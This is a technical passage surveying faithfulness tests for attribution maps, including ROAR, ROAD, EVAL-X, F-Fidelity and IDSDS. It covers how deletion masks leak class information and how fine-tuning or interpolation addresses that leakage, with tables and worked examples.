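Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. If the two are equally common, the class has an entropy of 1 bit. A perfect map marks the half with the object, and the tester fills that half with grey. This removes the object, but the position of the grey half still reveals the class. The mask information is 1 bit, and the feature information is 0 because the mask already determines the class. The mitigator is also 0, so the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can reach 100% accuracy, which is the worst possible result for a map under ROAR.

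If the tester could instead fill the deleted half with matching background, every altered picture would show only background and the network could do no better than chance. The mitigator would be 1 bit, the outcome would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the perfect map would get the best possible score. The table also includes a map that always marks the empty half. Values are in bits.

| Map marks | Fill | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
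|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The object | Background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The empty half | Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The empty half | Background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome separates the perfect map from the useless one with a background fill but not with a grey one. Yet the feature information is zero in all four rows, even in the last two, where the object is in full view, because it measures only what the image adds to the mask, and the mask already reveals the class. So feature information is not quite what a tester wants to measure. A good fill helps here simply because the network can't detect where the hole was.

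Testers can fill a deleted region perfectly when they made the test images themselves. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses images that the benchmark's designers altered, and fills each deleted region with pixels from the clean original.

When the least relevant pixels are deleted first, leakage has the opposite effect. Rong and colleagues describe a map that ranks pixels so that deletion starts at the top of the picture for one class and at the bottom for the other. In this deletion order, high accuracy after retraining counts in the map's favour, so the map gets the best possible score without identifying any relevant pixels. Leakage can therefore make the ranking of methods depend on the deletion order.

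### How much real masks reveal

To measure leakage on photographs, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 that labels 84.5% of the intact test images correctly. They tested eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained new networks on the masks, without any pixels from the photographs. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%.

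To check whether a network can find the mask in a filled image, they also had a small network with three convolutional layers classify each pixel as original or filled in. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was the mean colour. Both conditions for leakage were therefore met, because the masks revealed the class and the mean-colour fill revealed the masks. Some of the class information in the masks may come from the object's outline, and some may come from the explained network's own prediction, since the maps were computed from that network.

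The shape of a deleted region can also reveal the class to a network that never trained on images with deletions. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers covered whole objects, leaving only their outlines. For classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than the paper's own technique, which also masks the network's intermediate layers.

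*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that methods that learn which pixels to select can also learn to encode the prediction in the selection. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite its example from handwritten digits, where the selection was a black background pixel that predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy. They define an explanation as encoding if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label even when the values of those inputs are known. An extreme case is a procedure that reports a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. The choice of feature reveals the diagnosis even though neither feature is a symptom.

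Puli and colleagues also prove that ROAR can give its best score to an encoding explanation. In their example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are coin flips. If $c=1$, the label matches $a$ nine times in ten, and otherwise it matches $b$ nine times in ten. The explanation selects $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$. Deleting the selected flip leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the ROAR score is perfect. But the explanation never selects $c$, even though $c$ determines which of the other two flips predicts the label.

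### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

The remedy that Rong and colleagues propose, noisy linear interpolation, relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

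Each direct neighbour has twice the weight of a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to one. If some neighbours are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

For example, suppose a vertical edge separates an area of brightness 0.6 on the left from one of 0.3 on the right, and two pixels side by side are missing, one on each side of the edge. Call them $a$ and $b$. The known neighbours contribute 0.45 to $a$ and 0.30 to $b$, so

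$$a=0.45+\tfrac{b}{6},\qquad b=0.30+\tfrac{a}{6}$$

The solution is about 0.51 for $a$ and 0.39 for $b$, which turns the sharp step into a gentler slope. Finally, the method adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't find the filled pixels by checking which ones are exact averages of their neighbours.

ROAD is a deletion test that uses this fill:

1. Compute the maps of the trained network for all test images.
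2. Delete the top-scored pixels. Rong and colleagues use seven fractions between 10% and 90%.
3. Fill the gaps by noisy linear interpolation.
4. Give the filled images to the original network and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat with the lowest-scored pixels deleted first.

Unlike ROAR, ROAD tests the network that the maps explain. Testing one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. The small network used to detect filled pixels made far more mistakes with the new fill than with the mean colour.

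### Whether the two orders agree

Rong and colleagues ranked the eight methods at each fraction deleted and computed rank correlations between versions of the test. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 on Food-101.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, interpolation |
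|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On both data sets, interpolation makes the rankings with and without retraining similar, which is the main argument for skipping retraining. It also changes which methods rank highest. On CIFAR-10, with retraining and deleted pixels filled with the mean colour, SmoothGrad was the worst of the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and the best when the least relevant were deleted first. With interpolation, SmoothGrad was the best in both orders and VarGrad was the worst, almost the reverse of the ROAR results on ImageNet.

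The evidence that ROAD makes the two orders agree is weaker. On Food-101 without retraining, the orders agreed when deleted pixels were filled with the mean colour, but not when they were filled by interpolation. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves there are so close that small differences change the ranking. They also think perfect agreement may be undesirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

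Leakage is probably not the only cause of the disagreement. Without retraining, a network cannot learn to link the holes to a class, yet the two orders disagreed just as much on CIFAR-10 when the holes were filled with the mean colour. A generative fill hid the mask even better than interpolation, but the two orders agreed less than they did with interpolation. Their correlation was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without.

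Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose another cause. They delete random regions and measure how much of the original class's probability remains, which shows how robust a particular network is to a particular fill. If the probability collapses even under random deletion, all the most-relevant-first curves fall quickly, so the least-relevant-first curves leave more room to tell the methods apart. If the network is robust to the fill, the most-relevant-first curves leave more room.

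The same fill can affect two networks with the same architecture differently. Blücher and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 handled patches of the mean colour poorly, while a ResNet-50 trained with heavier image augmentation stayed confident. They recommend scoring each method by the gap between its two curves, which gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of deleting regions. Picard and colleagues did not get a stable ranking from a similar subtraction, so the success of this approach may depend on the set-up.

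### Interpolated images are still unfamiliar

Noisy interpolation hides the deleted region but doesn't restore what was there. It fills large gaps with smooth, blurry areas and a little noise, and an ordinary network has not trained on images like that. The table shows how much this matters for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10. It gives accuracy in per cent, with the most relevant pixels deleted first.

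| Fraction deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour, retrained | 74.94 | 75.62 | 74.95 | 73.73 | 65.18 |
| Mean colour, original network | 44.06 | 21.99 | 14.67 | 11.50 | 10.90 |
| Interpolation, retrained | 69.72 | 67.28 | 67.52 | 66.46 | 60.37 |
| Interpolation, original network | 67.66 | 54.05 | 45.63 | 36.87 | 24.55 |

With 10% of the pixels deleted and interpolated, retraining raises accuracy by only 2 points, so the original network still works well on these images. With 90% deleted, retraining raises accuracy by 36 points. Some of that gain may come from cues the original network never used, but a gap this large is a reason to trust the early part of a ROAD curve more than the rest. A high rank correlation can obscure the gap because it measures agreement in order, not the accuracies themselves.

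Interpolation also favours some mask shapes. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) kept only a small share of each image's pixels and filled the rest with ROAD's interpolation. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. They compared it with Integrated Gradients and two controls that ignore the network. The table gives the average probability of the original class, in per cent, over 100 ImageNet images.

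| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16, 10% kept | ViT-S/16, 20% kept | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 10% kept | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8 | 81.3 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.3 | 74.9 | 47.1 | 72.9 |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6 | 66.1 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| Box in the centre | 13.5 | 33.7 | 17.4 | 38.3 |

On ViT-S/16, keeping a random tenth of the pixels did far better than keeping the tenth chosen by Integrated Gradients. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that interpolation can rebuild the whole picture from evenly spread pixels but has little information to use when the pixels form a compact box. When the top pixels are deleted instead, this should favour maps that delete solid regions, which fits the finding of Song and colleagues that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score. A scattered random control is therefore too hard to beat when the top pixels are kept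 and too easy to beat when they are deleted.

Transformers don't need a fill, as Jain and colleagues showed by dropping patches. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and removed patches by blocking them in the network's attention. The best methods had a deletion area of 0.336, against 0.512 for a random control. With an extreme black fill, the best method was barely distinguishable from the control, at 0.346 against 0.355. This poor separation may be largely due to the choice of black, which was far darker than anything in the scans. Filling with each scan's own minimum brightness separated the best method from the control almost as well as blocking did, with areas of 0.323 and 0.476. The comparison did not include interpolation.

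### ROAD in recent papers

ROAD is available in Quantus, an open-source library of tests for explanations, and has become a routine measure of faithfulness. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses it as an additional check that a new method's results do not merely reflect the objective the method was trained on. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it instead of the ordinary deletion test to avoid the artefacts, and instead of ROAR to avoid the computation needed for retraining.

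Both *H-Sets* and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) delete only the most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that ROAD gives consistent results whichever order is used. The correlations of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101 don't justify using only one order. Nor do the full ROAD results of Trędowicz and colleagues for ten methods on ViT-B/16, where the rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.3. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the ten when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, but sixth when the most relevant pixels were. One reason is that its lowest-ranked pixels have negative scores, so deleting them raises the output.

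In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) use both deletion orders. Their ROAD score is the class probability after deleting the least relevant pixels first minus the probability after deleting the most relevant first, averaged over four fractions of pixels deleted. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, this score was low for uninformative maps, such as random ones. One such map, with the same value everywhere except at two pixels, scored well on two other common measures.

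Like other deletion tests, ROAD uses only the ranking of a map's pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every score in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which keeps the ranking but brings most scores close to the maximum. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, although the new map marked much more of the picture as important.

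## Training one network on random deletions and scoring maps against it

In ROAR, the attribution maps determine which pixels are deleted, so a retrained network can learn the class from the shape of the holes. ROAD disguises the holes by interpolation and does not retrain the network, but images with large interpolated areas are still unlike the network's training images. An alternative is to train the network on images with randomly placed holes. Deleted regions then become a normal part of its input, and their position carries no information about the class. Because this training doesn't use attribution maps, one network is enough to test every attribution method.

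### Counterfactual training on text

Hase and colleagues objected that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs depend on the random seed. They proposed this remedy for text classifiers and called it counterfactual training. Each text in a training batch appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with all but a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words hidden. Choosing the words with an attribution method would take far too long, because a single explanation can require thousands of passes through the network.

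Training on random deletions reduced accuracy on intact texts only slightly. Across six data sets, Hase and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.7 points and a maximum of 1.5. When they hid random words, networks trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The method of removing words also mattered much less. With ordinary networks, replacing words with zeros could reduce accuracy by 10 points more than replacing them with the MASK token.

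Hase and colleagues then compared explanation methods with two measures. Sufficiency is the confidence the network loses when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Scores were often much worse on the new networks. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of one method fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They explain that it is easier on an ordinary network to find a set of words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme. Another possible cause is that a network that has learned to answer from a few words may stay confident after losing the best ones, because it has learned to use the others.

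The method in that example was random search, which draws many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It uses the network to score every draw, so it is not a random control. Hase and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only their own parallel local search, which runs ten searches side by side, consistently beat random search. Each starts from a random set of words, swaps a selected word for an unselected one, and keeps the change if the score improves.

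Both searches optimise the score that the test reports, so beating LIME shows that they optimise well but adds little independent evidence of faithfulness. Such optimisation is less worrying on a network trained with hidden words, because the network learned its responses to incomplete texts from data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed what can happen when those responses don't come from data. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that recognises masked texts and returns whatever confidence gives the best score, leaving predictions on intact texts unchanged. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of LIME rose from 0.38 to 0.82, and that of randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Counterfactual training can't stop anyone from building such a wrapper.

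The training and test inputs match only loosely, because the comprehensiveness test hides as few as 5% of the words, while at least half are hidden in the training copies.

### EVAL-X, a separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* leaves the original classifier alone and trains a second one, EVAL-X, to judge the explanations. During training, each feature of each input has an independent chance of one half of being hidden. The training maximises

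$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

where $r$ is the random mask, $m(x,r)$ is the input with the masked features hidden, and $q$ is the probability that EVAL-X gives the correct label $y$. At the optimum, $q$ is the true probability of the label given the visible features, whichever features those are. The tester then shows EVAL-X only the features that an explanation selected, and records its accuracy.

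Scoring with EVAL-X detects explanations that encode the answer in the choice of features. On handwritten digits, L2X, a method that trains a selector and a classifier together, reached 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. EVAL-X has not learned the selector's code, and its accuracy on the same pixels was 11.4%, close to guessing. For INVASE, a similar method, accuracy was 93.1% with its own classifier and 50.3% with EVAL-X.

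In practice, though, a single visible pixel is an unusual input for EVAL-X too. The digit images have 784 pixels, so a random mask leaves about 392 visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. Training on such masks determines very little about the output for one visible pixel, so EVAL-X is extrapolating here. The low accuracy is still believable, because one pixel gives little information about which digit it came from.

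A bigger problem is that EVAL-X is trained on the labels and never uses the classifier that the maps explain. If that classifier recognises boats by the water around them, EVAL-X will still give a good score to a map that selects the hull. Hase and colleagues make the same objection, that its scores may not reflect faithfulness to the original network. Hsia and colleagues also found two simple ways to encode the label that get optimal scores from EVAL-X, although it is meant to detect encoding. Some encoding escapes detection because a selector with access to the prediction can pick any words typical of that class. EVAL-X will then predict the class from them, even if the classifier relied on something else.

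### F-Fidelity, a fine-tuned copy

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) stay closer to the original network by fine-tuning a copy of it on images with up to 10% of the pixels, chosen at random, set to zero. This made a large difference to the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, as the table shows (in per cent).

| Pixels deleted at random | 0% | 5% | 10% |
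|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.23 | 56.70 | 41.81 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 73.10 | 73.12 | 72.97 |

The test also limits how much it deletes. From the $s$ highest-scored pixels of an image with $d$ pixels, it removes a random selection of

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

pixels, where $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit from the fine-tuning. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels. If the tester considers the top 30%, or 307 pixels, half of them would be 153, so the limit applies and the test removes 102. It repeats this 50 times per image and records how often the copy loses the right label. A second version removes low-scored pixels in the same way, and there a good map should cost little accuracy.

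To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to maps and assumed that each noisier version was worse than the one before. A sound test should recover this order. The table gives the rank correlation with this order when the test deletes high-scored pixels, with the signs set so that 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. SG-SQ stands for SmoothGrad-Squared, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

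| Test | CIFAR-100, SG-SQ | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SG-SQ | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Limited random removal, original network | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion and ROAR both ranked the noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity did best overall, but the third row shows that most of the improvement came from deleting fewer pixels at random. Fine-tuning visibly improved the results in only one of the four columns. The check is also weaker than it looks, because noise changes a map's shape as well as its accuracy, so a test that only scored compact masks above scattered ones would recover the same order.

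F-Fidelity needs only one round of fine-tuning, however many explanation methods are compared. Comparing two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, and the gap grows with each additional method.

Training and test still don't match perfectly. Fine-tuning spreads deletions over the whole image, while the test concentrates them where the map has high scores. If the tester considers the top 10% of pixels and these form a solid region, the test removes half of that region. Scattered deletions of at most 10% of the pixels would almost never remove half of a region that size.

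### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting so little that the fine-tuning can cover every kind of deletion in the test. To compute their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), they divide the image into a grid of 16 patches and never remove more than one. In the usual 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch is 56 by 56 pixels. The procedure has five steps.

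1. Take an off-the-shelf network and fine-tune it for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). In half of the training images, chosen at random, replace one random patch with zeros. After the usual rescaling of pixel values, zero is the data set's mean colour.
2. For an intact evaluation image, compute the fine-tuned network's attribution map for the correct class, and add up the scores within each patch.
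3. Delete each patch in turn, always from the intact image, and record how far the logit of that class drops.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops.
5. Average the correlations over all evaluation images.

If $A_m(x)$ is the sum of the map's scores in patch $m$ and $x^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch, then

$$\text{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_m(x_n)\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16},\ \big\langle f_c(x_n)-f_c(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

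where $N$ is the number of images, $c$ is the correct class of each image and $r$ is the Spearman correlation. To compute $r$, replace both lists of numbers by their ranks. When there are no ties, and $d_m$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $m$ among $P$ patches,

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

Here is an example with four patches instead of 16.

| Patch | Map score | Rank | Logit drop | Rank | Squared difference |
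|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $r=1-\tfrac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8$. The map's ranking has the two most important patches swapped and the rest in the right order. Only the order of the scores matters, so $r$ would still be 0.8 if patch A had a score of 50 instead of 0.5. The sizes of the drops don't matter either, which is why Hesse and colleagues consider the measure suitable for comparing networks as well as maps.

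They also argue that the proportions of intact and altered images match exactly between training and testing. Half of the training images are intact, and each of the 16 patches is missing from one image in 32, so there are 16 intact images for every image missing a given patch. The test compares the intact image with 16 altered ones, which gives the same ratio if the intact image is counted once per comparison, although the network processes it only once. The exact ratio probably matters less than both kinds of image being common in training.

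The proof that masks can't leak the class is short. Let $M$ be the mask and $C$ the class. Their mutual information is

$$I(C;M)=H(M)-H(M\mid C)$$

Fine-tuning draws the mask at random, independently of the image and its label. Knowing the class therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the mask, so $H(M\mid C)=H(M)$ and $I(C;M)=0$. For example, in a data set where objects appear on the left for one class and on the right for the other, a grey patch is equally likely on either side for both classes. The proof depends entirely on this random choice, and Hesse and colleagues point out that cutting along the outlines of objects could bring the leakage back.

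### How much the fine-tuning changes the network

IDSDS scores the maps of the fine-tuned network, so its results apply to the original network only if the two are similar. Hesse and colleagues first compared the two networks' accuracy on intact images and after deleting from each image the patch whose removal did the most harm. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network. Values are in per cent.

| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch deleted, before | Worst patch deleted, after |
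|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12 | 76.92 | 41.94 | 53.97 |
| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 72.07 | 36.39 | 46.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43 | 82.74 | 57.92 | 64.55 |

Fine-tuning did little harm on intact images, where the largest loss among the eleven networks Hesse and colleagues tried was 0.67 points. The ResNet-50 gained 12 points on images with one of 16 patches greyed out. Either a single grey patch had been unfamiliar enough to cause errors, or the network learned to get more out of the other 15. Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining 23-point gap between intact and damaged images to lost evidence. The gap is larger than a typical patch would produce, because they removed the most damaging patch from each image.

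Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks work in the same way, so they also measured the average absolute difference between the networks' probabilities for the correct class, and between their Grad-CAM maps.

| Networks compared | Difference in probability | Difference in Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original and fine-tuned | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, original and fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.039 |
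| Original ResNet-50 and original VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

They also looked at the images that most strongly activate randomly chosen units in the last convolutional layer, and found much the same images before and after fine-tuning. Together, these results suggest that the fine-tuned network is similar to the original. But the comparison between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 is a lenient standard, because those two have different architectures and differ in accuracy by more than four points. A stricter comparison would use a ResNet-50 given the same extra training without deletions, which would show how much of the 0.049 comes from the deletions. The outputs and maps also don't show whether the original and fine-tuned networks rely equally on each patch, which is what the test measures.

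The ranking of methods changes little when the fill or the random seed changes. Hesse and colleagues repeated the procedure with random noise and with a strong blur as the fill, each time fine-tuning the network on the fill used in the test. The new rankings had correlations with the original of 0.99 for noise and 0.96 for blur. Between five random seeds, the correlation was at least 0.996. Ordinary deletion rankings changed far more when Picard and colleagues varied the fill, though they tried eleven fills rather than three.

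Changing the number of patches from 16 to 4 gave a correlation of 0.93, and changing it to 64 gave 0.90. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Which methods do best on ResNet-50

These are the scores of some of the methods on the full ImageNet evaluation set. The last column comes from the same test on the original network, without fine-tuning. "Absolute" means the test ignores the signs of the scores.

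| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Gradient, absolute | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise reference, absolute | 0.125 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference, absolute | 0.111 | 0.174 |
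| Input×Gradient, absolute | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad | 0.102 | 0.220 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 |

Even the best score is low. A random ranking of 16 patches will reach 0.25 on about one image in six. The average over so many images is precise, so Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM clearly contain real information about this network, but there are only weak grounds for trusting the order of patches in any single map. Networks designed to be explainable can score much higher.

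Integrated Gradients did better with random noise as its reference image than with zeros. This is surprising because the test replaces deleted pixels with zeros, and in a linear model the best reference is the one that matches the replacement values. The black ball problem may explain the difference, since with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients assigns almost no importance to pixels close to the mean colour.

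SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method in the table that Hesse and colleagues applied it to, which agrees with its poor result in ROAR. But SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two methods that did very well in ROAR, did worse here than plain Integrated Gradients. One likely reason for the disagreement is that ROAR gives better scores to maps that delete solid regions, while in IDSDS every method is scored on the same 16 squares.

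The effect of signs is less uniform. Hesse and colleagues state without qualification in a conference poster that taking absolute values impairs performance, but the full results support this only for the better methods. Taking absolute values halved the score of Integrated Gradients with a noise reference but raised that of Input×Gradient from 0.070 to 0.103. The general advantage of signs is partly a matter of definition, because deleting a patch can raise the logit, and a map without negative scores can't distinguish such a patch from one that doesn't matter.

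Absolute values had done better in many earlier experiments, and Hesse and colleagues investigated why. They also did better in an ordinary deletion test on the original ResNet-50. But when the researchers recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did better. They suggest that the sign of a score matters most when the altered image is close to the one the map explains, and its size matters most when much of the image is gone. This would explain why IDSDS favours signed maps, since deleting a single patch changes the image only slightly.

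Grad-CAM also outperformed the plain gradient on a different test, F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-18 with 5,000 ImageNet images, and Grad-CAM did better whether they deleted the high-scored or the low-scored pixels. However, they had fine-tuned the network on the same images they used for the comparison.

### What changes without fine-tuning

The methods rank in much the same order in both columns of scores, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 19 methods in the full comparison. Someone who wants only a rough ordering could skip the fine-tuning, which took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

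The top of the ranking does change. Without fine-tuning, the four best methods are all Grad-CAM or close variants of it. Integrated Gradients with a noise reference rises from fifth place to first with fine-tuning, because its score hardly changes while Grad-CAM's falls by about a third. Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad falls from sixth place to twelfth. Fine-tuning lowers 17 of the 19 scores, and the exceptions are two forms of Input×Gradient that score near zero.

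Perhaps the original network reacts most strongly to a strange grey square when it covers the main object, which is where Grad-CAM usually puts its highest scores. That reaction would improve Grad-CAM's result, and fine-tuning would remove it. But fine-tuning changes both the maps and the logit drops, so another possible explanation is that it makes all the drops smaller, and their order then depends more on minor details that no method predicts well. Scoring the original network's maps against the fine-tuned network's drops, and vice versa, would help separate these explanations. Hesse and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they justify fine-tuning mainly by the theoretical advantage of familiar inputs.

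### What a single deletion can't show

With patches of 56 by 56 pixels, IDSDS doesn't measure whether a map marks the right part of a patch. A map that marks a bird's eye gets the same score as one that marks the blank sky beside it if the eye and that sky are in the same patch. Fine-grained methods such as Integrated Gradients therefore lose an advantage they might have over the coarse maps of Grad-CAM. Hesse and colleagues accept this because deleting every pixel separately would take too much computation, and choosing only the interesting pixels would make the mask depend on the image.

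Redundant evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose a photograph has four patches, of which two contain a goldfish each, one contains water and one contains a bare wall. The logit for "goldfish" is 5 points higher if at least one fish is visible, and 1 point higher if the water is visible. A sensible map could split the 5 points equally between the two fish.

| Patch | Map score | Logit drop when deleted alone |
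|---|---|---|
| First goldfish | 2.5 | 0 |
| Second goldfish | 2.5 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either fish alone doesn't change the logit, because the other one is still there. If tied patches share their average rank, the Spearman correlation is −0.27, so a reasonable map scores worse than a random one would on average. Deleting both fish together would lower the logit by 5, but IDSDS never does that. The ordinary deletion test still has the advantage of eventually removing both.

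Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores combinations of patches, but argue that the only exact explanation of a network is the network itself, so every map is a simplification and no single level of simplicity is correct. That is fair, but it means a map can score low either because it is wrong about the network or because it measures something other than the effect of deleting single patches. Hsia and colleagues object more broadly to tests that remove features. They argue that making the inputs familiar fixes an obvious flaw but gives no positive reason to think the test measures what people want from an explanation.

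The choice of question also determines which method would score highest. Occlusion, with the same 16 patches and the same fill, computes exactly the logit drops that IDSDS uses as its standard, so it would get the maximum score of 1. Hesse and colleagues left it out of their comparison. A user who only wants to know which of 16 patches matters most can find out with 17 passes through the fine-tuned network, without Integrated Gradients. Other methods are worth using if they add detail within the patches or account for combinations of them, but IDSDS can't test either ability.

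### Staying close to the original network

Training on deletions makes the test inputs in-distribution by changing the network, and hiding more pixels may change it more. When Zheng and colleagues raised the share of pixels hidden during fine-tuning, the fine-tuned copies became more robust, and some kept an accuracy above 60% with half of the pixels gone, but they agreed less often with the original network's predictions. In the example of the two goldfish, training that frequently hid one of them would teach the network to rely on either, even if the original had used only the first.

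IDSDS probably changes little about how the network uses its input, since each patch is missing from only one training image in 32. EVAL-X and counterfactual training hide half of the input or more, so they can test many combinations of features, including redundant ones. However, the network they test may have learned to use its input differently.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lighter correction, called MCal, that leaves all the weights of the network as they are. It passes the logits $z$ through one extra step,

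$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

and trains only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the label the network gave to the intact one. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this amounts to about a million numbers, against some 25 million in a ResNet-50. The paper reports results competitive with retraining. A correction of this kind can counteract a general drift towards labels such as "crossword puzzle", but it can't recover evidence that earlier layers failed to extract because a grey square disturbed them.

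The mismatch disappears if people use the fine-tuned network in place of the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa with masked words from the start, so that the model people use is also the one tested. It reports no loss of performance on any of 16 data sets. The ImageNet accuracies suggest that the same is possible for image classifiers, at least when only one patch is missing. But a hospital that has bought a finished classifier may be unable to replace it, in which case an IDSDS score describes a fine-tuned copy rather than the classifier the hospital uses.

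## Filling deleted regions with realistic pixels

A hospital that can't replace its classifier can still test it by filling each deleted region of an image with pixels that could plausibly have been there, instead of training a network to accept holes. The pixels come from an inpainter, a generative network that completes pictures with missing parts. If the inpainter is good enough, the altered image is in-distribution for the original classifier, so the test applies to the network the hospital uses.

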